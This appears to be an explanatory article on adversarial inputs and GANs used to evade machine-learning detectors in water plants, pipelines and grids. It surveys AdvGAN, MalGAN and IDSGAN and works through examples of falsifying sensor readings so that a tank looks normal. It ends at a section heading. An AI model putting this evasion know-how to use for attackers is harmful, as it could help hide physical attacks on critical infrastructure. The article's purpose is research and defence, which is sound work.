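# Generative adversarial networks and adversarial inputs to machine learning in critical infrastructure

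## What is an adversarial input, and where does machine learning sit in a plant?

An adversarial input, or adversarial example, is data that someone has altered or invented to make a learned model give the wrong output. A learned model is a program that takes its behaviour from example data instead of rules written by a programmer. Familiar examples are spam filters, face recognition systems and malware scanners, all of which people have fooled. Operators of water plants, pipelines and power grids have also begun to use learned models. Their data are mostly sensor readings, and a wrong output may mean that an alarm fails to sound. One tool for producing adversarial readings is a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks trained against each other until one of them produces realistic data.

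### From the sensor to the detector

An industrial control system consists of the sensors, controllers, actuators and supervisory computers that run a physical process. It is a type of operational technology, which the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do.

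In a plant with a water tank, a sensor measures the water level and sends the value to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer that runs one part of the process. The PLC compares the value with limits set by engineers and sends commands to the actuators, for example to open the inlet valve or start a pump. It also reports the water level and the states of the valve and pump to the supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, the computers that gather readings from all the PLCs and show them to the operators. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2020) describes an arrangement in which the SCADA system then feeds the readings to a detector, which labels the process at each time step as normal or under attack.

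The detector therefore receives only the values that reach the end of this chain, which may differ from those the PLC acted on. Many devices in the field are decades old and support neither authentication nor encryption, so Erba and colleagues assume that an attacker with access to the plant's network can read and replace some of the values sent between the PLCs and the SCADA system. The detector and the operators may then receive a normal level reading when the tank is about to overflow. The Stuxnet malware set a precedent when it changed the speed of centrifuges at a nuclear site while falsifying the reported sensor readings, so that the monitoring showed nothing unusual.

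Any sizable plant has several programmable logic controllers (PLCs), each running one stage of the process. An attacker who controls one PLC, or one network link, can falsify the readings from that stage but not those from the others.

### Which learned models plants use

Researchers and vendors have proposed learned models for several jobs in such a system. Process-anomaly detectors check whether the sensor readings fit together as they do in normal operation. Network intrusion detectors look for messages that do not belong in the traffic between machines. Some designs do both. *Adversarial Machine Learning Beyond the Image Domain* (Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues, 2019) describes one for gas pipeline data that reduces network and sensor traffic to a fixed list of states and predicts which state should come next. In power grids, learned models can check the measurements used in state estimation,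 which is the calculation of a grid's voltages and flows from many imperfect measurements. Demand forecasting models predict how much electricity or water customers will want, so that the operator can plan supply. An attacker would want the forecast to be wrong, since it has no alarm to silence.

It is much less clear how many plants run any of these. The most useful public account is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published in December 2025 with eight other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. This guidance places uses of AI on the Purdue model, a common scheme that ranks a plant's equipment from field devices (level 0) to business networks (levels 4 and 5). Predictive models typically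 work at levels 0 to 3, and large language models at levels 4 and 5. According to the guidance, some modern PLCs already run small, pre-trained models for local anomaly detection or load balancing. One level up, models may search SCADA data for early signs of equipment trouble and alert the operators. At the level of the whole site, models may use archived readings to predict when machines will need maintenance.

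This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the agencies describe their list as examples of "established and potential" applications, mostly without marking which is which, and give no adoption figures. They do not specifically discuss demand forecasts or checks on grid measurements. Several firms that sell security monitoring, including Darktrace and Nozomi Networks, contributed to the document. The document does support the claim that some control systems contain learned models, and that an operator may own one without having sought it. CISA and its partners report that vendors increasingly build AI into their devices, such as models that predict how a grid's frequency will move. They advise operators to demand details of such features in their contracts, and to limit active control by AI unless a person is in the loop. Public adoption figures for 2026 remain hard to find, so claims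 about how exposed the sector is are based largely on what is possible and what vendors offer.

### How a detector decides that a reading is abnormal

Many of the experiments on plants concern reconstruction-based detectors. Engineers train such a detector on a record of normal operation. The model learns to compress each set of readings into a shorter summary and to rebuild the readings from that summary. Since the summary has no room for everything, the model has to rely on the regular relations between sensors. It rebuilds familiar combinations well and unfamiliar ones badly, and the gap between a reading and its rebuilt version, the reconstruction error, serves as the measure of strangeness. The usual formula is the mean squared error. For n sensors with readings x₁ to xₙ and rebuilt values x̂₁ to x̂ₙ:

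MSE = (1/n) × [(x₁ − x̂₁)² + … + (xₙ − x̂ₙ)²]

In an invented plant with two sensors, a detector raises an alarm when the mean squared gap between the sensor readings and the model's reconstruction of them exceeds 0.1. The sensors first report (5.0, 3.0), which the model reconstructs as (4.9, 3.2). The gaps are 0.1 and 0.2, so the mean of their squares is (0.01 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.025, and the detector raises no alarm. Later the sensors report (5.0, 4.0), which the model reconstructs as (4.7, 3.4). The gaps are now 0.3 and 0.6, so the mean of their squares is (0.09 + 0.36) / 2 = 0.225, and the detector raises an alarm.

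A value of 4.0 on the second sensor may be ordinary at other times, but the training data did not include 4.0 alongside 5.0. Fixed upper and lower limits on each sensor would miss this combination, which is much of the reason learned detectors are attractive.

We can use the same numbers to show what an adversarial input does. Suppose the true state of the plant is (5.0, 4.0), and an attacker replaces the second value with 3.0 before it reaches the detector. The detector receives (5.0, 3.0), computes an error of 0.025 and raises no alarm, although the plant is still at (5.0, 4.0). This takes no skill with two sensors, but with dozens, all linked by the physics of the plant, the attacker must find false values that are consistent with one another and with every remaining true reading.

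The threshold matters as much as the model. A lower threshold catches more attacks but produces more false alarms. A detector that checks the plant once a second makes 86,400 decisions a day, so a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand would mean about 86 false alarms daily. CISA and its partners warn that such errors distract operators and can lead to further human mistakes, and they advise plants to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real events. Operators therefore have good reason to tolerate some error, which an attacker can exploit to avoid detection. Averaging errors across sensors can also hide an attack. If the plant in the example had 45 sensors and the model rebuilt the other 43 perfectly, the two gaps that raised the alarm would give a mean of 0.01, far below 0.1. Each plant therefore has to set its threshold using its own normal data.

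Other detectors predict the next reading instead of rebuilding the present one. Zizzo and colleagues built one for a single tank in a water-treatment testbed, a small working plant for research, with one sensor for the flow into the tank and one for the water level. They trained a neural network on normal data to predict how the system would evolve, and subtracted prediction from observation to get the residual. An alarm depended on a running total of the residuals over a window of the last 100 values:

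Cₜ = Cₜ₋₁ + max(0, rₜ − μ − σ)

Here rₜ is the current residual, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the residuals in the training data. Only the part of a residual that exceeds the normal spread is added to the total, and a second total does the same for downward deviations. A small deviation that persists will eventually push a total over the threshold, even if no single reading looks alarming. But with the thresholds the researchers chose, the method would have raised two false alarms for the flow sensor even on the training data.

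### Evasion and poisoning

The attack on the two-sensor detector was an evasion, in which an attacker gives a false input to a trained model. In poisoning, the attacker supplies false data during training. If someone had added many pairs close to (5.0, 4.0) to the record of normal operation, the model would have learned to rebuild them accurately. The true reading would then have passed with a small error, so the attacker would not have needed to falsify it.

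An attacker who wants to poison a model needs early access and patience, while evasion requires access to live readings during the attack. Plants are vulnerable to both. Models lose accuracy as processes change, so CISA and its partners recommend refining them with new operational data. This advice is sound, but it lets anyone who can falsify readings during the collection period influence the next version of the model. In the same guidance, CISA and its partners advise operators to include adversarial inputs and data poisoning in their threat models.

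The standard vocabulary comes from NIST's taxonomy, whose current edition is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It classifies attacks on predictive models by the stage of learning at which they occur and by the attacker's objective, capabilities and knowledge. The three objectives are availability breakdown, which denies other users timely and reliable access to the system; integrity violation, which makes the model produce outputs that suit the attacker; and privacy compromise, which extracts information about the training data or the model. Evasion is an integrity violation, and poisoning can be used against either integrity or availability. Model theft counts as a privacy compromise, but an attacker could also use a stolen copy of a detector to practise evasion.

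Their glossary defines an adversarial example as a modified sample that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. A GAN can also generate a whole sequence of readings that isn't based on any particular true reading, but this makes no difference to a detector at the end of the chain.

Vassilev and colleagues trace the idea to work that predates the present wave of neural networks: a theoretical study by Michael Kearns and Ming Li in 1988 and two 2004 papers on spam filters. Those filters were linear, meaning that each word raised or lowered a message's score and the total determined whether the message was blocked. A spammer could get an advertisement through by adding innocent words until the total fell below the threshold. In 2013 two groups, Christian Szegedy's and Battista Biggio's, independently showed how to defeat more complicated models, which many researchers had hoped would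 be harder to fool. They used the model's gradient, which measures how a slight change in each input number affects the output, to find the most effective changes. With image classifiers, these changes could be too small for a person to see. Szegedy and his colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples". Later researchers misled face recognition with printed eyeglass frames and a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers, and applied the method to speech, text and network traffic.

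Attackers outside the laboratory have often used simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues report a case in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, with no sign of gradient methods. Proof that an elaborate attack works is therefore weak evidence that criminals will use it, though a plant may face opponents with more time and money than a phishing gang.

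### What an attacker may know and control

Research on images usually requires the falsified picture to stay close to the original so that a person notices no change. Zizzo and colleagues argue that such measures of distance are much less meaningful in a control system. The change from 4.0 to 3.0 in the two-sensor plant is large, but it succeeds because the result looks normal. They propose describing an attacker by how many channels he can manipulate, what he knows of the computer systems and the physical process, whether he can choose when to begin, and whether he must fool a human operator as well as the detector. The need to fool an operator varies from plant to plant. An operator may well spot an odd tank level on a screen, but events in a power grid can happen too fast for anyone to react.

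The NIST taxonomy groups attackers into three levels by what they know about the learned system. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its training data and design. Few real attackers know this much, but the assumption lets defenders test a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals. A grey-box attacker falls between the two and might, for instance, know the model's design but not its parameters, the numbers set during training.

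Erba and colleagues distinguish what the attacker knows about the detector from what plant data he has, because the two can vary independently. In the two-sensor example, the pieces are as follows.

| Piece | In the two-sensor plant | Assumptions in Erba and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | The method of rebuilding each pair and averaging the squared gaps | White-box: known. Black-box: only the general scheme, a detector based on deep learning |
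| Parameters | The numbers fixed by training, and the threshold of 0.1 | White-box: known. Black-box: unknown |
| Training data | The record of normal pairs | All of it, or a limited amount of intercepted data |
| Features the attacker can see | The first reading, the second, or both | All sensors, or a subset |
| Features the attacker can change | The first reading, the second, or both | All sensors, or a subset |

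A feature is one of the quantities that the model takes as input, here a sensor reading. Formally, given readings x that the detector would classify as "under attack", the attacker looks for a change δ, affecting at most k of the n sensors, such that the detector classifies x + δ as "safe". In the example, n is 2, k is 1 and δ is (0, −1.0). The attacker must also find δ before the next reading is due, a time limit that someone altering a photograph does not usually face.

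An attack's success rate depends heavily on how the experimenter picks the k sensors. Erba and colleagues tested a best case, in which the attacker happens to control the most useful sensors, and a second case, in which the attacker controls only those connected to one compromised PLC. The second is closer to what an intruder would get, so a success rate from the first should count as an upper estimate.

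Experiments described as "black-box" can also assume quite different attackers. In most of the literature, a black-box attacker may query the model, which means submitting inputs and studying the answers. Vassilev and colleagues note that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. That is a modest number for an online image service, but every query to a plant's detector is a false reading that may set off the alarm, so the black-box attacker of Erba and colleagues makes no queries. An attacker who cannot query may still train a substitute model that approximates the target and craft the false readings against that. He then relies on transfer, the tendency of adversarial inputs to work on models they were not made for. He needs suitable data to train the substitute, which is why the table lists training data as a separate item.

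The taxonomy also lists six attacker capabilities: control over the training data, the training labels, the model, the source code and the inputs at deployment, plus the ability to query the model. Evasion in a plant depends most on control over the inputs. Control over labels hardly matters for the two kinds of detector described above, because engineers train them on normal data alone.

The taxonomy has no separate entry for knowledge of the physical process, which may be the most demanding requirement for attacking a plant. Zizzo and colleagues tried to hide an overflow of their tank from the detector and found it crucial to know how the system would evolve. An attacker without that knowledge can only pick the best false value for the next time step, and may reach a point where no plausible value is available. They gave their attacker complete knowledge of both the tank and the detector,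 and admitted that this made the attacker very strong. They thought it defensible to assume complete knowledge of the tank, because anyone planning more than the simplest attack on a plant has to understand the process anyway.

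## How does a GAN learn to produce adversarial inputs?

An attacker who cannot describe how a plant behaves may still have a record of its normal readings. A GAN can learn from this record to produce similar readings without anyone specifying how the sensors depend on one another. By itself, a GAN learns only to imitate its training data, so to obtain adversarial inputs, researchers add the target model, or a substitute for it, to the training alongside the generator and discriminator.

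### The game between two networks

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced GANs in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014), where they compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z, the noise, into an artificial sample G(z). The discriminator D receives a sample, real or artificial, and returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the sample is real. Training adjusts D so that real samples score high and artificial ones low, and adjusts G so that the artificial samples score high. Both adjustments work on one formula:

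min over G, max over D: V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E is the average over the real samples x in the first term and over the noise z in the second. V is highest when D scores every real sample near 1 and every artificial one near 0, so the discriminator's training pushes V up. The generator can affect only the second term, and its training pushes V down. This is called "minimax" because the generator minimises the maximum V that a discriminator could reach against it.

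For a fixed generator, Goodfellow and colleagues derived the best possible discriminator. If a sample x has probability p_data(x) in the real data and p_g(x) in the generator's output, its best score is:

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

In the two-sensor plant, suppose the pair (5.0, 3.0) makes up 30% of the normal record and 10% of the generator's output. The best discriminator then gives that pair a score of 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. If the generator produced the pair as often as the plant does, the score would be 0.5, which is no better than guessing. When this holds for every possible sample, V equals log ½ + log ½, or about −1.39. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this is the lowest V the generator can reach against the best discriminator, and that it reaches it only by reproducing the distribution of the real data.

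Their proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every step. In practice, training alternates between a few small updates to the discriminator and one to the generator. The generator's update depends on the discriminator's gradient.

That gradient can be very weak at the start, when the forgeries are crude. If a forgery scores 0.01, raising its score to 0.02 changes log(1 − D) by only 0.01. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested that the generator maximise log D instead, which rises by 0.69 for the same improvement. According to *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), the minimax form is of interest mainly because it is easy to analyse.

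### What the Wasserstein version changes

A stronger objective doesn't help much when the real and artificial data don't overlap. Suppose the second sensor always reads 3.0 and the generator always produces 4.0. A perfect discriminator separates the two, and V is 0. If the generator improves to 3.5, a perfect discriminator still separates them, so V stays at 0 despite the improvement. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses a two-point example like this to explain the appeal of a different measure, the Wasserstein or earth-mover distance.

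Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, built their version on that distance. It is the least cost of turning one distribution into the other, where, as *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) explains, the cost is the mass moved times the distance it travels. In the example the distance falls from 1.0 to 0.5 when the generator improves. Since nobody can compute it directly for complicated data, Arjovsky and colleagues trained a network f to estimate it:

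W = max over f: E[f(x)] − E[f(G(z))]

A network called the critic replaces the discriminator. It has a different name because it returns a score of any size instead of a probability, and no longer classifies samples as real or artificial. The critic's score may not change faster than its input does, a condition called a Lipschitz constraint. In the example, f(x) = −x meets this condition and gives scores of −3.0 and −4.0, whose difference is the correct distance of 1.0. Without the constraint, a critic could multiply its scores by a thousand, and their difference would no longer measure the distance.

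Arjovsky and colleagues enforced the constraint by confining the network's weights to a fixed range, which they called "a clearly terrible way" to do it. A wide range slows training, and a narrow one can make the gradients vanish. *From GAN to WGAN* (2019) lists both problems, along with unstable training, as unsolved in this design, and points to a later remedy that penalises steep gradients. Arjovsky and colleagues also found that the critic's estimate of the distance tracked the quality of the generated images, which gave them a practical way to monitor training. *Generative Models* (2026) notes that the original GAN has no reliable measure of progress, because its objective can rise or fall as training proceeds.

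### Adding the target model

Neither version of the game involves a detector. Xiao, Li and colleagues added one in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (2018), which describes a system called AdvGAN. Its generator takes a real input x and produces a change G(x). The altered input x + G(x) goes to the discriminator and also to the target model, and the results of both enter the generator's loss, the number that its training tries to reduce:

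L = L_fool + α × L_real + β × L_size

The realism loss, L_real, is the value of the GAN game with x + G(x) as the artificial sample. The fooling loss, L_fool, measures how far the target model's output is from the one the attacker wants. The size loss, L_size, is the average of max(0, ‖G(x)‖ − c), where ‖G(x)‖ is the length of the change, so it penalizes only length above the allowance c. The weights α and β set how much realism and size matter relative to fooling, which has a weight of 1.

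Consider two candidate changes to the same reading:

| Candidate | Realism loss | Fooling loss | Size loss | Total with equal weights | Total with a size weight of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 3.2 |

B scores better with equal weights because it fools the target model far more effectively than A does. A scores better when the size weight is 5, because the penalty for B's larger change rises from 0.5 to 2.5. The two score equally at a size weight of 2.5.

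One common fooling loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the target model assigns to the wanted answer. If the wanted answer is "normal", a loss of 1.5 means a probability of 22%, and a loss of 0.3 means 74%. The heavier size weight thus selects a small, realistic change that the detector would probably catch, which can make it useless to the attacker. Actual training uses the gradient of the weighted sum to adjust the generator's parameters a little at a time, rather than comparing finished candidates, so changes with a low total become more common in the generator's output.

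Xiao and colleagues tested AdvGAN on a set of handwritten digits with and without the realism term. It misled the target classifier as intended in 98.3% of cases with all three terms, and in 91.1% without the realism term. For small changes to images, the discriminator helps, but most of the success comes from the other two terms. The discriminator probably matters more in a plant, where a false reading may have to differ greatly from the true one, as Zizzo and colleagues argued. A penalty on the size of the change then does little to keep the reading believable.

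Xiao and colleagues report that AdvGAN placed first in a public contest with an "accuracy" of 92.76%, which is the accuracy of the classifier under attack, not the attack's success rate. The classifier had been trained to resist adversarial inputs, and AdvGAN misled it on about 7% of the images. Against other models hardened in similar ways, when the attacker did not know about the hardening, AdvGAN succeeded 5.6% to 29.5% of the time. These rates were mostly higher than those of the two rival methods, but *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) cautions that the advantage may not hold in comparisons with other attacks and defences.

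### When the attacker has only a substitute

Training the generator in this way requires the target model's gradient, which a black-box attacker lacks. Xiao and colleagues instead trained the generator against a substitute model, which they fitted in two ways. In static distillation, they fitted the substitute once, to the target model's predictions on ordinary images, before training the generator. In dynamic distillation, they refitted the substitute after each update of the generator, using the target model's predictions on the generator's latest output.

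Replacing the static substitute with the dynamic one raised the success rate from 30.7% to 93.4% against one digit classifier, and from 10.3% to 78.5% against a model that sorted small colour photographs. A static substitute did well in only one of the five tests, where it had the same design as the target model and reached 87.3%. An attacker who cannot submit inputs to a plant's detector has to rely on the static method, and may not know the detector's design either.

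### Altering a reading or inventing one

AdvGAN starts from a real input, whereas the original GAN generates the whole sample from noise. In the two-sensor plant, an attacker who alters readings would see (5.0, 4.0) and have the generator produce the change (0, −1.0). An attacker who invents readings would ignore the true state and send the detector a complete pair such as (5.0, 3.0). The size loss doesn't apply in the second case because there is no original reading to stay close to, so training relies mostly on the realism loss.

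To alter readings, an attacker needs to see the true values and compute a change before the next ones are due. He can prepare invented readings in advance, but he has to replace every value that the detector receives. If he controls only the sensors on one PLC, his invented values may contradict the true values from other PLCs. As an intermediate approach, a generator can invent some of the readings to match the rest.

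Most other attacks do a separate calculation for each input they alter. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step. It computes the target model's gradient for that input and changes every number in the input by a fixed amount in the direction that increases the model's error. Optimisation methods take many steps to search for the smallest change that works. A generator does this computation in advance, during training. In the comparison by Xiao and colleagues, AdvGAN took less than 0.01 seconds to produce 1,000 altered images, compared with 0.06 seconds for the fast gradient sign method and more than three hours for an optimisation method. AdvGAN's figure excludes training time.

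An attack that takes more than three hours to produce 1,000 images spends over ten seconds on each, which would be too slow against a detector that checks the plant every second. For a check every second, a trained generator's speed advantage over the fast gradient sign method is too small to matter. The generator also no longer needs the target model. Xiao and colleagues call this setting semi-white-box, because the attacker needs the model's internals only during training. But the generator's behaviour is then fixed, so if the operator refits the detector to new data, the attacker has to check whether the generator still works and perhaps retrain it.

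### MalGAN and IDSGAN

The idea of using a target model's classifications to train a generator is older than AdvGAN. *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN* (Hu and Tan, 2017) applied it to malicious programs. The paper represented each program as 160 ones and zeros, each recording whether the program called a particular operating system function. Its generator, MalGAN, took the list for a malicious program, together with some noise, and proposed functions to add. It could not remove any, because removing a function the program needs might stop it working.

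MalGAN uses a substitute detector in place of the usual discriminator. The substitute learned from the labels that the target detector gave to MalGAN's own output and to harmless programs. The generator's loss was only the substitute's estimate that the altered program was malicious, which corresponds to AdvGAN's fooling loss without the realism or size loss. Hu and Tan assumed that the attacker knew which features the target detector used but not its algorithm or parameters, and could query it without limit.

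Hu and Tan tested MalGAN on 180,000 programs, about 30% of them malicious, with six kinds of detector. On programs held back from training, the detectors caught between 92% and 96% of the original malware and at most 0.2% of the altered versions. When the attacker and the detector learned from separate sets of programs, which is more realistic, the highest detection rate for altered malware was 2.1%. Hu and Tan then retrained one detector on the altered malware until it caught all of it. When they retrained MalGAN against the new detector, detection fell back to zero after one pass through the training data. Ten rounds of this ended the same way. The attacker had an advantage because it could freely query each new version of the detector.

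Lin, Shi and Xue (2018), in *IDSGAN*, brought the approach to network traffic. Their generator altered records of attacks so that an intrusion detector would take them for normal connections. The design followed the Wasserstein version, but the critic again learned to imitate the target detector from its verdicts. Each record in their data, a standard collection called NSL-KDD, had 41 features, such as the protocol or the number of recent connections to the same machine. To keep the attacks working, Lin and colleagues divided the features into four groups and left unchanged the groups that they considered essential to each type of attack. In a further test they also froze a random selection of the others. The results for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a machine with traffic, were as follows:

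| Target detector | Original attacks detected | Altered attacks detected | Altered attacks detected, with more features frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 82.4% | 0.0% | 25.7% |
| Naive Bayes | 84.9% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Neural network | 82.7% | 1.6% | 48.4% |
| Logistic regression | 79.9% | 1.2% | 34.0% |
| Decision tree | 75.1% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| Random forest | 73.3% | 1.3% | 26.0% |
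| Nearest neighbours | 77.2% | 0.9% | 71.0% |

The last column is the most informative for anyone defending a plant. The generator's success depended heavily on how many features it could change, and when more features were frozen, it lost nearly all its effect against the nearest-neighbour detector. Lin and colleagues also report detection rates of almost zero for two rarer types of attack, in which an intruder tries to gain access or higher privileges. But the detectors had caught only 0.6% to 12.7% of these attacks before the generator altered them, so the rates had little room to fall.

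### The feature-space objection

Both experiments produced lists of numbers. Hu and Tan altered lists of ones and zeros, and Lin and colleagues acknowledged that they had not applied their method to raw traffic. Critics object that such a list may not correspond to any program that runs or any traffic that a network could carry. For example, when the IDSGAN generator altered denial-of-service records, some of the features it could change were summaries of the previous 100 connections. An attacker cannot set such a feature for a single connection, but would have to send a sequence of connections that produces the required value, and those connections have features of their own.

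Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) made the objection precise in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. They distinguish the problem space, which contains real objects such as programs, from the feature space, which contains the lists of numbers that describe them. A feature mapping φ turns an object z into its list, x = φ(z). An attacker who has an altered list x + δ that the model misclassifies still needs an object z′ for which φ(z′) is close to that list, and for software there is usually no formula for inverting φ. The attacker also cannot follow a gradient through φ, so attacks on real programs can hardly use gradient methods directly, according to *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021).

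According to Pierazzi and colleagues, an attack on real objects has to specify four things:

- the changes that the attacker can make, for example only additions;
- the behaviour that the object must keep;
- how it will look plausible to a person who inspects it;
- which ordinary processing it must survive, such as the removal of code that never runs.

Changing one feature of a real object also tends to change others. Code that an attacker adds to introduce one feature may contain several more, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. These can shift the model's output in either direction.

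Such attacks are possible despite this objection. Pierazzi and colleagues later built one for Android by transplanting pieces of harmless apps into malicious ones. In experiments with a dataset of about 170,000 apps, they automatically generated thousands of malicious apps that evaded a leading malware classifier and its hardened version, typically in a few minutes per app. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) also describes GAN-based successors to MalGAN that work closer to real files, using a program's bytes instead of a list of its functions.

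The evidence for network traffic is more mixed. *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (2025) checked the output of several standard gradient and optimisation attacks against the rules that valid traffic records obey, such as limits on values and fixed relations between features. Some attacks produced as many as 80.3% invalid inputs, and many were much less effective when restricted to valid ones. These attacks did not use GANs, but a generator trained without these rules could also produce invalid records. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri et al. (2026) point to later systems that follow more of the rules, including NIDSGAN, a GAN that applies constraints on traffic records, and PLAA, which constructs the packets themselves. They present their own results on altered features as evidence of a weakness in the model, but do not claim that every altered record could exist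 as traffic.

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) enforced explicit rules in the form of eight arithmetic relations between features, but still could not guarantee that a sequence of packets existed for each altered record. Some features depended partly on replies from the machine under attack, and an attacker influences those replies only indirectly.

A detector that reads sensor values directly is easier to attack in this respect, because the list of numbers is very nearly the object itself. An attacker who can replace values on the network can send exactly what the generator produces. Keeping those values physically consistent is still difficult.

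### Why training fails

A GAN can do well on its own loss and still be of little use, for example through mode collapse, in which the generator turns nearly all its noise into a few outputs. *Generative Models* gives the example of a generator trained on handwritten digits that draws only the digit 8. Goodfellow and colleagues warned of this in 2014, calling it "the Helvetica scenario", and attributed it to training the generator too long without updating the discriminator. The generator's best response to a fixed discriminator is to repeat whatever scores highest.

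Arjovsky and colleagues claimed that the Wasserstein GAN made mode collapse impossible if the critic reached its optimum before each generator update. But *From Approximation to Emergence* states that the method does not eliminate mode collapse and that the critic is not guaranteed to reach its optimum in practice.

An evasion rate does not reveal this failure. A generator that always produces the same convincing stretch of tank levels could fool a detector that judges each stretch separately, giving a near-perfect evasion rate. In a plant, however, an operator might notice that the level had followed the same curve all day, and a simple rule against repeated data would catch the repetition. Experimenters therefore need to measure the variety of the output separately.

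Training may also fail to converge. When both players are neural networks, the game does not meet the conditions under which theorems guarantee convergence to a solution. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) therefore classes the usual training methods as practical techniques, not exact solvers. Hu and Tan saw the detection rate fluctuate as MalGAN trained, so they kept the version of the generator with the lowest detection rate on a separate set of programs. This is reasonable in a laboratory, but an attacker who cannot query the detector cannot measure the detection rate to choose a version this way.

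Newer designs may have reduced the problem. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) dispute the common view that GANs are hard to train in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN*. They propose a loss that addresses both mode collapse and the failure to converge, and their simplified GAN outperformed a well-known predecessor on several image datasets. However, their mathematical guarantee applies only once training is already near a solution, and good results on images don't establish that the method would work on a plant's sensor data.

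The remaining cause of failure is that the discriminator and the plant's detector are different models, which would be a problem even if training went perfectly. The discriminator learns to tell real data from the generator's output, while the detector learns to rebuild or predict data, so the boundary between acceptable and suspicious can differ between them. Even a perfect imitation of normal data would trigger the detector as often as normal data does, so its evasion rate would be 100% minus the false-alarm rate. An imperfect imitation might pass the discriminator and still contain an error that the detector is sensitive to.

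Putting a substitute detector into the loss solves this only if the substitute is accurate on the unusual inputs that the attack creates. Hu and Tan saw this approach fail when they tried a gradient method in place of their generator. They fitted a substitute neural network to a random-forest detector, using ordinary programs, and altered malware until the substitute classified it as benign or no permitted change remained. The real detector still caught 91% of the altered malware in the test set. Refitting the substitute to the altered programs cut detection to 46% on the programs used for training, but detection stayed at 90% on new ones. MalGAN, which received the detector's own classifications throughout training, evaded the same type of detector almost every time.

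## Why are sensor readings hard to falsify convincingly?

Someone who alters a photograph to fool a classifier usually controls every pixel, has plenty of time and can test each version first. An attacker in a plant rarely has any of these advantages. Erba and colleagues list four requirements that false readings must meet to deceive a reconstruction-based detector:

- They must work even though the attacker can change only some of the readings, because several separate devices run the plant.
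- They must fit the physical process, which means agreeing with the other sensors and following plausibly from earlier readings.
- They must reduce the detector's reconstruction error, whereas most attacks in other fields push a classifier from one label to another.
- They must be ready before the next reading is due.

### A tank with three meters

Consider an invented tank with a base of 10 square metres, a level sensor, and flow meters on its inlet and outlet pipes. The flows determine how fast the level changes:

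change in level = (inflow − outflow) / area

Water normally enters the tank at 20 cubic metres an hour and leaves at 12, so the level rises by (20 − 12) / 10 = 0.8 metres an hour. An attacker then increases the outflow to 25, which makes the level fall by 0.5 metres an hour, but reports the usual rise of 0.8. The flow meters still report the true flows, so the reported rise differs from the change they imply by 1.3 metres an hour, even though a rise of 0.8 is normal for this tank.

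The table shows what happens when the attacker falsifies other readings. Levels are in metres an hour and flows in cubic metres an hour.

| Falsified readings | Reported change in level | Reported inflow | Reported outflow | Change in level that the flows imply | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 | 20 | 25 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Level | +0.8 | 20 | 25 | −0.5 | 1.3 |
| Outflow | −0.5 | 20 | 12 | +0.8 | 1.3 |
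| Level and outflow | +0.8 | 20 | 12 | +0.8 | 0 |
| Level and inflow | +0.8 | 33 | 25 | +0.8 | 0 |

Without false readings, the numbers are consistent, but an outflow of 25 is about twice the usual value and would probably raise an alarm by itself. Falsifying both the level and the outflow makes the tank look normal. However, if the next stage has its own inlet meter, that meter reads 25 while the tank's outlet meter reads 12. Falsifying the inflow instead of the outflow moves the contradiction upstream, where the pump is delivering 20, not 33. Each correction requires another false reading, and the next stage often has its own PLC, so the attacker has to gain control of a second device.

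*Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems* (Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues, 2019) measured how much access an attacker needs to hide a physical attack from a detector, using recordings from Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a scaled-down six-stage treatment plant in Singapore. When the detector monitored 12 sensors, the attacker had to falsify an average of 2.87 of them. When it monitored 26 sensors and actuators, the average was 3.74. The number depended heavily on how far the disturbance spread. In the 12-sensor case, attacks that set off alarms on fewer than six sensors required 1.4 false readings on average, while those that set off six or more required 5.63.

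These figures come from conditions that favoured the attacker, who knew the detector completely, could predict the plant's behaviour apart from sensor noise, and could choose which sensors to falsify. An intruder confined to one PLC may be unable to reach the sensors that the disturbance affects.

### Consistency over time

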